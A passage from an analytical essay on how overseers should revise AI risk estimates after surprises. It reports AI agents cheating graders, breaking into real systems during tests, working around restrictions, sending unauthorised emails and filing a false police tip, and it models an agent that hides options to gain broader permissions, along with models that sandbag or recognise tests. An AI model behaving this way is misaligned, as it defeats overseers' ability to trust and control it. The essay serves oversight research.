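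When an AI system scores unexpectedly high, evaluators need only update the probabilities they already had, by conditionalisation. If the system uses a method nobody anticipated, they also have to decide what they meant by "success". If a test reveals a consequence nobody anticipated, they have to ask which other models and tests could lead to it.

### Scores that beat the forecasts

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures the share of real freelance projects on which AI agents produce work that judges consider at least as good as a professional's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half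 the time.

| Measure | Earlier best | Later best |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| 50% time horizon | about 1 hour (March 2025) | up to 27 hours (November 2026) |

*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports the FrontierMath scores. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the later Remote Labor Index score, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the 27-hour figure.

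Two of the tests changed between these dates. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 problems corrected and 7 removed, out of an original 48. Early models may therefore have lost marks for right answers, but faults in the test can explain only part of the rise. The 2025 model's score of 5% means it solved two or three problems. Even with credit for all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved at most 15 of the remaining 41, or 37%, while the 2026 score corresponds to 40 of 41.

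The time horizons are harder to compare. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its older tasks. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

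These results were all on the existing list of possibilities, because a score lies between 0 and 100% and a time horizon is some number of hours. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, an online prediction market, gave a 57% chance that the year's best score would fall between 60% and 80%, and a 4% chance that it would be 90% or more. That last outcome was improbable but already on the list, like AlphaGo's 37th move, so conditionalisation covers it.

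A forecaster who was also wrong about the rate of growth needs to revise that rate as well as the score. Until 2025, time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, a time horizon of one hour in March 2025 would grow to about 7 hours by November 2026, a quarter of the 27 hours METR found. A forecaster who starts again from 27 hours but still assumes a seven-month doubling time will probably forecast too low again.

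A better forecaster has credences about the growth rate itself. Suppose she began with 80% on a doubling time of seven months and 20% on four months, and that a result of 27 hours or more had a 5% chance at the slower rate and a 60% chance at the faster one. Multiplying each credence by the corresponding chance gives 0.04 and 0.12, so after the result her credence in the faster rate is 75%. Further low forecasts would raise it again, but the same few models produce most of the record scores, so several low forecasts in the same few months may amount to little more than one piece of evidence about the speed of progress.

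Forecasters can also overcorrect after a surprise. In January 2026, a forecaster who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence and now works at METR gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. A month later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The forecaster decided that the January figure was much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. The November result of up to 27 hours is close to the original forecast. This is a reason not to rebuild a forecast on one noisy measurement, although it doesn't refute the higher guess, which concerned tasks like METR's older ones.

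High scores on checkable tasks also don't guarantee the same progress elsewhere. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave 68 mathematical conjectures still open in August 2026 to GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that had nearly completed Tier 4. It settled 3% of them on a budget of $300 per conjecture. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with those on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. An overseer whose risk estimate depends on how well AI does messy work shouldn't use a benchmark to estimate how fast that ability is growing.

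### A forecast overtaken during the survey

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting events) to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

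The panel also predicted when a model would reach 8 hours at 80% success. The median expert chose 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Getting from 1.5 hours to 8 takes about 2.4 doublings. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, models would get there in autumn 2027, so both medians imply that progress will slow. That could happen, but anyone who uses these forecasts in a risk estimate is also assuming a slowdown.

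The results appeared in June in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which also covers artificial general intelligence. The institute defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' forecasts therefore imply a roughly 40% chance (half of 80%) of that agreement by 2050.

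The panel had changed its mind only a little since the previous summer. The experts' average rating of how much AI will have affected society by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts much more in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* called the part of this speed-up due to AI very unexpected. Before then, the member who expected the fastest progress had given a 50% chance that AI could replace a company's entire human research staff before 2029. Now all of them expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

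Conditionalisation can produce a small or a large revision, depending on what people believed beforehand. If they didn't record those beliefs, nobody else can tell whether they responded to the evidence or to the mood at the time.

### Settling an update beforehand

A forecaster can avoid that problem by stating in advance how a given result would change her estimate. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for biological risk in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

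The panel then estimated this probability again, assuming that language models had reached various capabilities by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which concerns troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected models to reach that level only after 2030. But when the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio measured how teams of virologists did on the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match the top team. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* dates o3's result to April 2025.

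The two risk figures fit the late date they expected. Let q be an expert's probability that models would have the capability by early 2026. The overall risk is an average of the risk with the capability and the risk without it, so

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × (risk without the capability).

Since no risk can be negative, q can't exceed 20%, though this limit is rough because medians from a group needn't obey the equation exactly. So the finding was a large surprise, though it concerned a listed possibility. An expert with these credences who learned only that models had the capability should have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% at once.

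Like priors written down in advance, conditional forecasts make it harder to pick a convenient number after the event. They can also account for how companies and governments respond. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

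But people rarely learn only the condition they were asked about. The experts would also have learned that the capability had arrived years early, which might mean other dangerous capabilities were closer than they thought. They might instead have concluded that a high test score indicates less practical danger than they had assumed. So 1.5% is the right answer only if nothing else they learned affects the estimate.

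A later study examined how forecasters respond to results, using a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks. Some could use language models, and the others could use only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters before the results came out. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete all three core tasks, against 12% of the others. Only 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of the others did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

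This time the forecasters had expected too much from AI. When 65 of them answered again, 26 had lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 had kept it and 9 had raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change. They have already forecast how the next trial's results would affect their estimates. If a quarter of the novices with language models succeeded and only 5% of those without them did, their median estimate would be 0.7%.

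One institute found that expert forecasts about AI were too low for a written test and too high for work at a laboratory bench. Multiplying every forecast by a standard factor to correct for underestimating AI would therefore be a mistake. An overseer should keep separate records of how well people predict scores and how well they predict effects.

Some researchers want to collect estimates in advance for a range of possible evaluation results. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts judge how a model that can solve tasks of a given difficulty would change each step of a harmful scenario, so that any new score can immediately be converted into a new risk figure. METR (2025) worked with the institute on a smaller pilot, in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how AI progress would accelerate, and how that would affect society, given several hypothetical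 evaluation results.

No schedule could have included a row for route N, but the database overseer's schedule could have included one for "outside testers find an unlisted route that damages records", with a risk estimate of 6%. That estimate would depend on a guess about how bad such routes tend to be.

### New ways to pass a test

A mild example of a new method comes from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose designers had planned for right and wrong answers. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each solved a problem by the mathematician Jay Pantone, who found both solutions valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Epoch counted the problems as solved.

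This was reasonable, because the answers were correct. But "solved" now covers both solutions that use the argument the author had in mind and solutions that avoid it by calculation. Someone using the score to predict whether a model can do original mathematics would want to know how many solutions are of each kind, though this wouldn't matter to someone who only needs correct answers. In the terms used for run 301, the discovery refines "solved", and the total needs no correction.

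METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases of cheating. An automatic scorer sorts runs into successes and failures, but a run in which the model gets the right result by exploiting the scorer fits neither category, because the model has completed the test without doing the task. METR now routinely looks for such runs. It runs each task six times, flags suspicious attempts with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and has several people review them before it changes any scores.

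Here the evaluators revised both the numbers and the procedure. Reviewers now search for the kind of cheating that originally surprised the evaluators, which is what an overseer should want. But a kind of cheating that nobody has seen before could still be counted as a success.

### Consequences outside the test

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. Such tests are meant to measure whether a model can break into a practice target, so their scores do not record break-ins to other people's systems. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs to look for such cases.

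In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction. The obvious outcomes for an overseer to list would have been that it finished the task within the restriction or stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

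The suspension prevents the same harm during testing, but it lets evaluators see less of how models behave on live websites, where customers will use them. It doesn't reduce the chance that a released model will do something similar. If anything, the October cases should raise an overseer's estimate of that chance, and further tests without live access can lower the estimate only by a limited amount.

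Anthropic has also changed its monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent tests, which is similar to the re-reading of logs recommended under the third position. In tests that used its own isolation software, it found no model that had broken through to outside resources it wasn't supposed to reach. It did find that models had used faults in the set-up, but none of these faults led to outside systems being compromised.

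Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 described the model sending emails without permission. New tests can also uncover problems in older models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, newly developed tests showed that both Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, were more vulnerable to harmful misuse when they operated a computer through its screen. Opus 4.5 had already been on sale for about two and a half months. A risk estimate based on the older tests could therefore have been too low even if the model's behaviour had not changed since its release.

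Evaluators can then test for each behaviour they discover. Anthropic did this in case studies of agents that altered records, hid a change to some code or mislabelled a transcript. It argued that concrete examples let developers test for similar failures and build safeguards. Anthropic has also reported substantial progress on an earlier set of tests, in which models resorted to blackmail. Such progress lowers the risk from the behaviours tested, but it is weaker evidence about other behaviours because developers knew what the tests measured while making the improvements.

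In all these cases, the clearest revisions are to tests and safeguards. Changes in anyone's estimated probability of harm are harder to see, partly because developers often state it in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". One reader might take that to mean 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 200, so an estimate could rise fiftyfold and keep the same description.

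### Why the published cases can't simply be counted

Published cases may misrepresent how often unforeseen behaviour does harm, because developers may not be equally likely to publish harmful and harmless surprises. Suppose an overseer finds 20 published accounts, 4 of which involve harm. This matches the one-in-five figure from the earlier examples, but the true share is about 5% if developers are five times as likely to publish a harmful surprise as a harmless one, or about 33% if embarrassment makes them half as likely to publish it.

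Even careful evaluators publish only part of what they know. METR says its time horizons aren't a complete record of the most capable models, because it can't measure every release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Readers can see METR's main conclusions about risk but can't check most of the reasons for them.

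A count of surprises also leaves out any that nobody has detected yet. In July 2026, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. A count made in August would have missed this case, which *Fortune*, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and other outlets reported in October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

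Anthropic's July review of 141,000 runs is more useful than another striking anecdote because it gives the total number of runs examined. An outside overseer who also knew the number of incidents and the rule for choosing which runs to review could estimate how often such incidents occurred in those tests. Applying that rate to a different system, or to a model's work for customers, would still require evidence that the conditions were similar.

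## Does it matter that the AI chose what to reveal?

The four positions mostly assume that the agent had no influence over which behaviour the reviewers saw. But an AI agent that can tell when people are watching might show them some routes and not others. Economists have studied the same problem with sellers, contractors and managers who know of options the other side has never thought of.

### When hearing of an option is evidence

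Hearing of an option can change old beliefs even when nobody has a motive for mentioning it. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) describes someone who watches another person do questionable things. He is fairly sure he understands the situation, so he concludes the other person is irrational. Then he becomes aware of something he had never considered. He has learned nothing new about the other person's behaviour, but he now knows he hadn't understood the situation, so it is more likely that the behaviour made sense.

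Their model represents his suspicion that he is missing something with "shadow propositions", placeholders for things he can't describe. Only some of the states he considers possible contain placeholders. When he becomes aware of something new, he drops the states that have no placeholder for it and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. He then replaces the placeholder with the new idea. If the idea could fit several placeholders in a state, he divides that state's probability among the interpretations, but the model doesn't determine how.

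Suppose the database overseer is 75% confident that the list of routes is complete. A gap would suggest that whoever wrote the list didn't understand the agent well, so the overseer puts the chance of harm in an in-place merge at 1% if the list is complete and 5% if it isn't. The weighted average is 2%, as before. The chance of a visible failure is 8% either way, so the odds of a safe merge to a harmful one are 45:1. Then a colleague sketches N on a whiteboard, which shows that the list is incomplete. The chance of harm rises to 5%, and the odds fall to 87:5, or about 17:1. Reverse Bayesianism would have kept them at 45:1.

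This works only for an overseer who already had some doubt that the list was complete. If the overseer was certain it was complete, Halpern and Piermont place no constraint on what to believe after finding a gap. The odds also change only because the overseer linked gaps in the list to careless merging.

### Why an informed agent hides the middle

Unlike the colleague at the whiteboard, the agent in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) has something to gain. The agent could be a purchasing manager who knows of more products than the head of the company. For every job, the manager prefers a higher option than the head does, such as a more expensive product. Neither can pay the other to behave differently, and the head can permit only products that she can name. The game has four steps.

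1. The manager tells the head about some, all or none of the products she hasn't thought of.
2. The head decides which of the products she now knows the manager may buy.
3. The manager finds out what the job needs and buys one of the permitted products.
4. Both receive their payoffs.

Suppose products and needs both run from 0 to 1, with all needs equally likely. The manager's ideal product matches the need exactly, and the head's is 0.1 lower. Each loses the square of the distance between the product bought and their ideal. If the head knew every product, she would let the manager buy anything up to 0.8, because needs above 0.8 average 0.9 and so her ideal product for them averages 0.8.

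The manager does better by hiding every product between about 0.72 and 0.88. The head must then set the limit at either 0.72 or 0.88. Both are equally far from the 0.8 she would have chosen, and by assumption she settles such ties in the manager's favour. The manager loses some products just below 0.8 but gains a better one for the most demanding jobs. His average loss falls by about two-thirds, and hers rises by about a tenth. He benefits because using a product slightly different from his ideal adds very little to his loss, while a higher limit helps him on every job where the old limit was too low.

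Whether he hides anything depends on what the head already knows. In this example, if she knows of the product at 0.8, he reveals everything, because she will never permit anything higher. If the nearest product she knows of is at 0.77, he can hide only products between 0.77 and 0.83. He also hides more when his preferences are further from hers. The most valuable option for an overseer to know about is therefore the one at the limit of what they would permit.

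An AI agent that benefited from broad permissions could exploit the same gap. It might offer the database overseer a slow merge that often fails and a method that needs administrator rights over the whole database, but leave out a third option that needs temporary rights over one table. An overseer who would have chosen the third option might then grant the administrator rights.

What the manager reveals also depends on the form of the rules. If the head lists only forbidden products, he has no reason to reveal new ones, because he may buy whatever she hasn't thought of. A list of permitted products at least gives him a reason to mention those he wants.

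She could also let him request further products once he knows the job. In Auster and Pavoni's model, this helps her on average for a given level of awareness. She will sometimes approve a request she should refuse, because she can't compare it with similar products he might have proposed. But a manager who can ask later has less reason to reveal products at the start. In the example, allowing requests leaves her better off overall only if she already knows of a product within about 0.12 of the 0.8 limit.

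Some evidence for the theory comes from finance. In a survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors, those who knew less reported that advisers offered them fewer products, and they saw those products as more extreme. Because the investors reported this themselves, the results could partly reflect how novices perceive the products they are offered.

### Reading silence

Normally an overseer could defend against hidden options by treating silence as bad news. Halpern and Piermont illustrate this with restaurants that health inspectors grade from A to F. Restaurants with an A will post their grade in the window, so customers assume that a restaurant without a posted grade has a B at best. Restaurants with a B then have a reason to post theirs, and so on down the scale, until only those with an F have nothing to gain from posting. Economists call this unravelling, and some have used it to argue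 that companies will disclose financial information without being forced to.

The argument fails if customers don't know that grades exist, because they then can't infer anything from an empty window. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper show more generally, in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness*, that unravelling among cautious players occurs when everyone is fully aware but may fail when someone isn't. An overseer who has never thought of backups can't be suspicious that an agent's report omits them.

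Even a restaurant with a decent grade may hide it if customers might misread it. Suppose a customer thinks a meal is worth 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and so will pay up to 1.75. A middling restaurant that posts its grade can charge 2 if the customer understands the scale. But a customer who takes the grade for a "fail", which could mean either of the two lower values, will pay only 1.33. If the restaurant has to set one price in advance, it should post the grade only when it is more than 87.5% sure that the customer will read it correctly, since a customer who misreads it won't pay 2, and 0.875 × 2 = 1.75. An honest source might likewise withhold a minor flaw because an overseer could mistake it for a worse one, which makes silence harder to interpret even after the overseer learns what was missing.

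Experiments suggest that awareness isn't enough either. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) found that people weren't sceptical enough when others withheld information, and that those with the information didn't always disclose it as a result. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) describe the same pattern in earlier experiments where only one quality mattered.

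Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested the effect of unawareness directly. Sellers could disclose facts about a good that had two relevant qualities, and some buyers didn't know that the second quality existed. As the theory predicts, information unravelled when buyers knew about both qualities and not when they knew about only one. But it failed to unravel because sellers naively brought up the second quality and confused the buyers, which is not the reason the theory gives. An overseer may therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a disclosure even when nobody is trying to mislead.

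### Which options a source will mention

An overseer can also infer from a source's incentives which discoveries to expect from it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) models a buyer who hires a contractor without knowing his costs or all the levels they could take. Before she offers terms, the contractor can tell her about cost levels she hadn't considered, without saying which level is his.

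Suppose a buyer has thought of unit costs of about 1 and 2, but not 3. A contractor with costs of 3 will tell her, because otherwise she will offer him nothing worth accepting. If these are the only possible costs, the cheaper contractors will also mention the cost of 3, since it makes them look better and lets them earn more. But if she has thought only of high costs, no contractor will tell her about low ones. By the same logic, an AI agent that benefits from approval has a reason to mention routes riskier than its own, but no reason to mention safer ones it could have used.

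The buyer also has to ask which contractors would have told her about the cost of 3. Suppose she thought costs of 1 and 2 equally likely before she heard of 3. If every kind of contractor would have told her, the two stay equally likely, perhaps at a third each. If she concludes that a contractor with costs of 1 would have kept quiet, she rules that cost out and can't keep the old odds between 1 and 2. Francetich and Schipper therefore apply reverse Bayesianism only to the possibilities that the buyer hasn't ruled out by reasoning about incentives.

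That makes the rule usable in strategic settings, but it is all or nothing, like Karni and Vierø's own revision of it. If a contractor would probably have kept quiet but might have spoken, the rule leaves his odds unchanged. This matters for AI systems because overseers can rarely be certain what a system would have revealed.

### Getting people to pool what they know

A buyer can also design the process so that people gain from sharing what they know. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, give the example of two firms bidding for a project with three parts, *a*, *b* and *c*. One firm has overlooked *c* and bids 64 (23 for *a* and 41 for *b*). The other has overlooked *a* and bids 67 (38 for *b* and 29 for *c*).

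These bids can't be compared, because they cover different work. So a mediator sends both firms the combined list of three items and asks them to complete their bids without changing the prices they have already quoted. The first firm adds 16 for c and reaches 80, and the second adds 19 for a and reaches 86. The first firm wins, as it would have before, but if c had cost it 25, the second firm would have won.

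The process repeats until nobody has anything to add. A firm might still keep an item to itself if mentioning it would make the firm lose the contract. The mechanism therefore has the other participants pay a bonus to any firm that reports everything on the final list before anyone else does. Neither firm earns the bonus here, since each missed an item. Pram and Schipper prove that honesty is then each participant's best strategy whatever the others do, and that the process needs at most three rounds. They also review a scheme by Piermont for a single expert, in which the decision maker offers a new contract after each revelation.

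An overseer could copy the exchange of lists by having several testing teams work separately, then sending all of them a merged list of their results. The bonus is harder to adapt to an AI model, because it depends on the participant valuing money in a known way. No such process can reveal a route that none of the participants has thought of.

### The same route, found or volunteered

A small calculation shows how much the source can matter. Suppose the agent uses N in 5% of runs and N destroys records one time in five. The agent may also have another unlisted route, M, which it would use in a further 5% of runs and which would destroy records half the time. Thinking it over afterwards, the overseer gives even odds that M exists. All other runs are in-place merges with a 2% risk of harm. The total risk is then

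- without M: 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.029, or 2.9%
- with M: 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.053, or 5.3%.

Now suppose an auditor picks one of the agent's unlisted routes at random, and it is N. The auditor was certain to pick N if it is the only unlisted route, and had a 50% chance of picking it if M exists too. The credence that M exists therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the risk estimate is 3.7%.

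If the agent itself reports N, the estimate depends on how the agent chooses what to report. An agent that reports only what won't lose it approval mentions N and leaves out M. It would have mentioned N whether or not M existed, so the overseer's credence in M stays at 1/2 and the estimate is 4.1%. An agent that reports everything would also have mentioned M if M existed, so the overseer can rule M out and the estimate is 2.9%.

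| How the overseer learned of N | Credence in M | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Report from an agent that reports everything | 0 | 2.9% |
| Report from an agent with a 10% chance of being selective | 0.09 | 3.1% |
| Random audit | 0.33 | 3.7% |
| Report from an agent known to be selective | 0.50 | 4.1% |

All four estimates are above the original 2%. If q is the overseer's prior credence that the agent is selective, the overseer's credence in M after the agent reports only N is q/(1 + q). This equals the audit's one-third when q is 0.5. So in this example, a volunteered route is more reassuring than one found at random as long as the overseer thinks the agent is more likely to be open than selective.

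The calculation takes N's harm rate as given. If the agent also supplied the evidence for the one-in-five figure, it could have selected that evidence too, so the overseer should check the figure independently.

### Do current models choose what to show?

A selective agent of this kind has to recognise when someone is judging it, know what its options are and benefit from approval. Research from 2025 and 2026 offers most support for the first condition. Some advanced models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Some also behave better when they appear to have recognised a test, so a good result in a recognisable test may overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere. Researchers have also seen models underperform deliberately, mostly in situations that gave them a reason to. These findings do not by themselves show that models routinely review their options and decide which ones an overseer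 should see.

The best-known surprises look more like by-products of training models to finish tasks than deliberate disclosures. A model choosing what to show to win approval would have had good reason to avoid the cabin upgrade (which scored as a failure), the break-ins during cybersecurity tests and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. An agent may also work out an option only when a task calls for it, so that it had nothing to disclose beforehand. Auster and Pavoni's manager, by contrast, knows every option from the start.

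This is a good argument against treating every surprise as a calculated disclosure. It is weaker evidence that models conceal nothing, because the list of blunders would look the same if models had also concealed things successfully.

Selection can also happen without intent. Developers correct the bad behaviour they notice, so the bad behaviour that remains is more likely to be hard to see. If training had removed M from every run that resembled a test but not from ordinary use, testers would find N and never M, and the estimate would be 4.1%, the same as for the selective agent. To calculate this estimate, the overseer needs to know only how likely each route was to be discovered. Intent matters more when the overseer introduces a new check, because an agent that deliberately hides routes might adapt to it, whereas a by-product of past training would not.

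Developers fit the economists' assumptions better than their models do, because they have commercial interests and time to decide what to publish. Li, Peitz and Zhao study a firm that can tell consumers its product contains a possibly harmful ingredient without saying how much. A developer could likewise announce that its model sometimes works around restrictions but not publish how often. Overseers would then know about the behaviour but have to guess its rate.

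## What to do before the new estimate settles

After run 301, the database overseer has several defensible risk estimates, including four from the earlier examples, and the agent is due to run again tonight. The estimate is 2.4% under a prior that treats N as about as safe as the old procedure, and 3.8% if the overseer keeps the old odds. It is 6.1% if the overseer suspects that the agent has begun to improvise, and 11% if the overseer finds that the agent now uses N half the time.

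Suppose the overseer has three options, with these invented costs:

- Continue. The agent runs as before, which saves £500 a night in staff time. Destroyed records cost £10,000.
- Restrict. Staff check each new table and keep the old one for a week. The saving falls to £150, but destroyed records cost only £2,000 because staff can restore most of them.
- Pause. Staff merge the records themselves. The company saves nothing and, we assume, loses nothing.

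If the risk on each run is r, continuing is worth 500 − 10,000r pounds a night on average, and restricting is worth 150 − 2,000r.

| Option | Risk 2.4% | Risk 3.8% | Risk 6.1% | Risk 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | £260 | £120 | −£110 | −£600 |
| Restrict | £102 | £74 | £28 | −£70 |
| Pause | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Continuing is best if the risk is below about 4.4%, pausing is best above 7.5%, and restricting is best in between. So two overseers who disagree about the risk may still agree about what to do.

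An overseer can average the four estimates, weighted by its credence in each. If the credences are 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, in the order of the table, the average risk is 4.7%. Continuing is then worth £30 a night and restricting £56, so the overseer should restrict the agent despite being 70% confident that continuing is better. The higher estimates are less likely, but much more is at stake if one of them is right.

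### Caution without a special rule

The table leaves out harms that nobody has listed. Such harms can reverse a decision, as they did for the policy-maker in Steele and Stefánsson's example of solar geoengineering, the plan to cool the planet with reflective particles. Steele and Stefánsson point out that even its proponents admit that today's science cannot predict its global consequences.

To illustrate the reversal with made-up numbers, suppose spraying beats refraining by 6 units on average in the scenarios she can describe. She has a credence of 0.1 in consequences she can't describe, and expects those to make spraying 100 units worse than refraining. The overall difference is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 100 = −4.6, so she refrains. She reaches this decision by maximising expected utility with a catch-all on her list, and needs no precautionary principle or special dislike of risk.

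But refraining can have unforeseen consequences too, because the planet keeps warming. If those consequences narrowed the gap from 100 units to 50, the difference would be +0.4 and she should spray. We can't tell from history whether unforeseen effects will be good or bad. In the 1920s Australians released a moth that wiped out the invasive prickly pear, but some of the country's other biological pest controls ended badly. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who chose it over coal didn't know that it would affect the climate less, which was one of the best reasons for their choice. A catch-all therefore favours caution only if the new option's unforeseen effects are likely to be worse than the familiar option's.

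The database overseer has some reason to think so, since staff merged records for years before the agent arrived. Suppose that on one night in 400 the agent does something outside the list, at an average cost of £60,000. That lowers the value of both continuing and restricting by £150 a night. At a risk of 3.8%, continuing is now worth −£30 and restricting −£76, so pausing goes from the worst option to the best. Restricting is now the worst because keeping an old table protects only against lost records. A restriction that removed permissions the agent doesn't need might also prevent harms nobody has thought of. The result depends on a guess, and continuing would still be best if the average cost were below £48,000.

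### If the overseer won't average

Some overseers will think any credences they assign to the four estimates are arbitrary. They can instead judge each option by its worst expected value across the estimates, a rule economists call maxmin expected utility. The worst values are −£600 for continuing, −£70 for restricting and £0 for pausing, so pausing is best under this rule. Without the 11% estimate, the worst values would be −£110, £28 and £0, and restricting would be best.

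One pessimistic estimate can therefore determine the decision, even if everyone thinks it unlikely to be right. This gives people a reason to add pessimistic estimates if they want a pause and to remove them if they want to continue. An overseer who uses the rule should set the criteria for including estimates before working out what each one implies.

A more permissive rule, maximality, excludes an option only if some other option has a higher expected value on every estimate. With all four estimates, maximality permits all three options. Without the 11% estimate, restricting has a higher expected value than pausing on every remaining estimate, so maximality excludes pausing. Maximality represents the overseer's uncertainty more accurately than averaging does, but it may not help an overseer who has to choose tonight.

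### What a few days' delay is worth

The 11% estimate assumes that the agent has recently begun using N much more often, which the tables' creation dates could confirm or refute. Suppose an inquiry would take five nights and show which of the four estimates is right. The overseer is planning for 100 nights and has the credences given earlier. Restricting throughout is worth 100 × £56 = £5,600. After the inquiry, the overseer could choose the best option for the true risk, which is worth

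0.2 × 260 + 0.5 × 120 + 0.2 × 28 + 0.1 × 0 = £117.60 a night.

Restricting for five nights and then choosing is therefore worth 5 × £56 + 95 × £117.60 = £11,452, so the inquiry is worth up to about £5,850. The overseer's choice for those five nights matters much less. Compared with restricting, pausing would cost £280 on average and continuing would cost £130.

The gain depends on being able to change course. If the company dismissed the staff who used to merge the records, it couldn't pause later, and the overseer couldn't fully act on bad news. Some harm is also permanent even if the decision can be reversed. If each night carries an 11% risk of destroying records, five nights of continuing carry a 44% chance of destroying them at least once. That is a reason to prefer restricting while the inquiry runs, even though the expected loss from continuing is only slightly higher.

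The overseer could also use the time to think. West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, suggests treating unawareness as a lack of time to work out what one's knowledge implies. On that model, a person can estimate how much they may be missing and use the estimate to decide how long to keep thinking. This helps only if the overseer already knew that the agent could create tables and read backups, because a few more hours' thought might then have produced N.

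### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

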